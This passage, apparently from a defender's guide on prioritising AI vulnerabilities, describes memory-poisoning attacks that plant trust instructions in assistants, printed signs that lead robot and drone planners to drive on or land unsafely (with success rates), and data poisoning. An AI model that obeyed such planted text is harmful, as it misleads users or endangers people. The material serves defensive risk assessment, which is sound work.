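A defender should first check whether attackers are already using the flaw. If there is no sign of it, the defender can estimate whether they will by asking six questions, one about each of the five factors and one about the attacker's incentive. Permissions and incentive come first because a defender can examine them without a laboratory, and because attacks in the past cases depended heavily on whether there was something worth attacking and no easier way to get it.

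| Question | Evidence that answers it | A misleading answer | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permissions: what could the system do if someone misled it? | A list of what it can read and do without approval, including through connected programs | "It can only read", when it shares files with a more powerful program | It gains a tool, a memory or an automatic mode |
| 2. Incentive: who would gain, and do they have an easier way? | Past crimes with the same goal, and what the attackers earned | The worst imaginable outcome, with nobody who would want it | The easier way stops working, or the system guards something more valuable |
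| 3. Access: what must the attacker know, and can they see the result? | Tests by outsiders on the real product | A "black-box" success by researchers who started with inside information | The developer publishes the model, or its instructions leak |
| 4. Targeting: can the attacker choose this system and what it does? | The routes by which strangers' material reaches it | The number of people who use the product | The system starts to accept material from a new source |
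| 5. Noise tolerance: does the attack survive the journey to the model? | Tests in the conditions the system meets in use | Success on a digital file or a single photograph | The sensors or the processing change |
| 6. Reliability: how often does it work, and how many attempts are possible? | Successes and attempts on the current version | The best of many runs, or a low rate without the number of attempts | The model or the attack changes |

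If the answer to the first question is that a misled system could do nothing harmful, the flaw can wait, whatever the other answers are. A reassuring answer to any of the other questions makes the flaw less urgent but does not rule out an attack, because people have used attacks that were weak in each of these respects.

The severity of a flaw can depend on a user's settings. Constantin describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that exposed users' email, documents and calendars. The security firm Manifold, which found the flaw, rated it high severity by default but critical for anyone who had allowed the assistant to act without asking. A company that turns on such a mode should review its earlier decisions to leave flaws unfixed.

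New research can also change an answer. Grosse and colleagues found that studies of data poisoning assumed attackers could alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. A defender could have found that reassuring in 2024. A year later, the experiments with 250 documents suggested that a tiny share might be enough, so even companies that had changed nothing needed to reconsider the question about access.

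The answers still have to lead to a decision. Hurrying is worth the cost if

q × h > c

where q is the chance of a successful attack before the fix would normally arrive, h the harm it would cause, and c the extra cost of acting now. If an emergency fix costs $2,000 and an attack would cost $500,000, hurrying pays as soon as q exceeds 0.4%. For a system that could lose only $5,000, q would have to exceed 40%. The defender usually knows h and c much better than q, which is another reason to begin with permissions. Temporarily removing a permission may also be cheaper than an emergency fix.

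### Instructions in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants store notes between conversations, such as a user's job or preferred style. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant favourable notes about themselves. Their websites offered visitors an AI summary of a page, but accepting it also instructed the visitor's assistant to treat the company as a trusted source. Microsoft examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different such instructions from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including some in health or finance and one that sold security products.

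Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It is closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning, because it changes the assistant's notes, not the model's parameters. The attack was already in use when Microsoft published its findings, and free tools let people with little technical skill carry it out.

An assistant that only gives advice can do limited damage by itself, but a user may follow biased advice about money or health. Companies have a strong incentive to bias that advice, since they already pay for better positions in search results. A company can easily get access because it can buy the same assistant its customers use. It can't choose who accepts the summary, but visitors to its website are likely to include the customers it wants. The text reaches the assistant unchanged, though the note must stay stored until the user asks a relevant question.

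There is good evidence that people have tried this attack, but not that it has succeeded. It is also unclear how reliably it works. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier. It does not say how many users were affected or give a case in which a planted note changed a purchase.

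That justifies immediate measures that take little effort. Users can look through their assistant's stored notes and delete any they don't recognise, and companies can search their email for such links. Shutting down every assistant would be excessive. A company whose assistant helps choose suppliers has more reason to act quickly, and anyone who lets an assistant buy things should reassess the risk.

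*Guarding AI memory* (Microsoft, June 2026) describes how Microsoft checks material before its office assistant stores it and logs each change to the assistant's memory. It does not report how many attacks the checks stop. The log could help companies find out how often notes planted by attackers get through.

The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports more than 50 companies, apparently because it mistook the number of instructions for the number of companies.

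### Written signs that misdirect robots

Some robots use a language model to interpret camera images and decide what to do next. Because the model can read, it may treat words on a sign as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could exploit this. The attack is both a physical patch and an indirect prompt injection.

In the test on a real robotic vehicle, a second vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. The researchers photographed the scene in different light and from different positions, with and without a printed sign, and counted how often the model decided to drive on.

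| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In a simulation, a drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign. When the less safe roof had a misleading sign, the drone landed on that roof in 92% of runs.

These attacks tolerated noise much better than the stickers that failed on most commercial cars. But the researchers used general-purpose models on their own vehicle and assumed that the attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the developer's instructions to it. They argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documents.

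Other tests found lower rates. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes 5,670 trials with written notes in a robot's workspace. The attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Almost every time it succeeded, the model had mentioned the note in its reasoning, so the rate is roughly

success = P(mentions the note) × P(follows it, if mentioned)

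GPT-4o followed 76.7% of the notes it mentioned, Gemini 56.4% and Qwen 20.7%. Dividing the success rates by these figures suggests that GPT-4o mentioned the note in about 35% of trials, Gemini in about 52% and Qwen in about 24%. Gemini was less likely than GPT-4o to follow a note it had mentioned, but it mentioned notes more often.

Upgrading a model may change the risk. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a paper on wearable cameras, found in digital tests that larger models were generally more susceptible to attack. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give guidance, for example about directions or safety.

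A real attack on vehicles would require conditions that *CHAI* does not demonstrate. A vehicle on sale would have to let a language model move it in response to a sign without an independent check, and an outsider would have to know the instructions that vehicle uses. The incentive is also doubtful, because someone who wants to disrupt traffic can block the road.

The owner of an ordinary car therefore has no reason to act on this study. The developer of a robot that takes directions from a language model should test for the flaw before release, when it is cheapest to fix. In the workspace trials, three simple defences cut the attack's success rate by 75% to 100%. One hid text from the model, which could prevent a robot from reading labels it needs. Burbano and colleagues warn that a vehicle that ignored all writing would also ignore road workers' signs.

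A successful test on a commercial vehicle would be a reason to reassess the vulnerability, as would a product that gave a language model direct control of movement. A single real-world attack attempt would matter more than another high success rate in a laboratory.

### An early alarm and an early dismissal

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to find software flaws with AI, and warned that attackers could use such methods to hijack systems or steal data. The warning concerned ordinary software, not attacks on AI models. VulnCheck later checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help and found evidence of exploitation for only 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become public CVEs and one had been used in an attack. VulnCheck concluded that the danger was real but overhyped. It sells information about exploited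 flaws, so it had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

The alarm was premature as a forecast for the first half of 2026, but the data don't refute it for later years. VulnCheck compares the 1.3% with its overall figure of 1.4%, which includes attacks on old flaws, while many of the flaws found with AI had been public for only a short time. The count also includes only flaws whose finders took credit for them, which a criminal who found a flaw with AI would be unlikely to do.

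Lu and colleagues made the opposite mistake in 2017. They dismissed the danger to object detectors in general because a few attack methods had failed, and five months later some of the same researchers fooled two detectors. Their doubts about the practical danger have held up better.

Neither forecast included a probability and a date, so nobody can score it precisely. A forecast that has both can receive a Brier score:

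score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose attackers exploit 2% of flaws. Someone who forecasts 2% for every flaw averages 0.0196, and someone who always forecasts 0% averages 0.0200. The scores are almost the same, although the second person misses every attack. A long run of correct dismissals is therefore little evidence of good judgement, and a defender should ask how much harm each missed attack would have done.

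An alarmist who forecasts 90% every time does much worse, with an average score of about 0.79. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security warned that words such as "apocalypse" push companies into unproductive responses. He attributed some of the catalogue's growth to more organisations reporting flaws.

### What publication changes

Publishing a flaw saves attackers the work of finding it, but it also lets users protect themselves. Suppose the risk to an unprotected user is r₀ while the flaw is secret and r₁ after publication, and that a share w of users respond to the warning. Publication reduces the total harm if

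r₁ × (1 − w) < r₀

If publication triples the risk, it helps only if more than two thirds of users protect themselves. Companies are usually much slower to respond. Mell and Spring cite a monthly repair rate of 16%. At that rate, publication would do more harm than good in that month if it raised the risk by more than about a fifth. A serious, well-publicised flaw may get a faster response.

The main argument for delaying publication is that it gives the company time to fix the flaw. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until it has a solution or "sufficient mitigation", and then to agree on a date for disclosure. The argument is strongest when the company can make the fix on its own servers, because a short delay then protects every customer, as it did with EchoLeak. Microsoft says that three researchers who reported memory flaws through coordinated disclosure helped it design better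 protections.

Secrecy works less well if attackers already know about the flaw. For 23% of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data, exploitation was known on or before the day the CVE appeared. Secrecy also takes pressure off a vendor that ignores reports. Cline gave no substantive reply for more than five weeks, then removed its vulnerable tool within 30 minutes of publication.

Researchers who find a flaw in an AI product sometimes have no channel for reporting it to the vendor. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that only 64% had such a channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

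Developers may never eliminate prompt injection, so it makes little sense to wait for a complete fix before publishing. A researcher can instead publish the principle behind the attack, the affected products and the available defences, and give the working attack text only to the vendors. Several vendors may need it, since an attack on one model often works on others. But outsiders then can't check the claim or test their own systems, so a trusted third party may have to confirm it.

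The delay before a flaw is published is hard to measure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the number of days between when a CVE identifier is reserved and when it is published. This is a minimum, because the vendor may have learned of the flaw earlier, and it can't be calculated for AI flaws without an identifier.

The public catalogue can also lag behind other sources. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers already in public use that had no entry in the catalogue. Some of these flaws already had a published exploit. Defenders who rely on automatic alerts from the catalogue should also follow security notices from the companies whose AI products they use.
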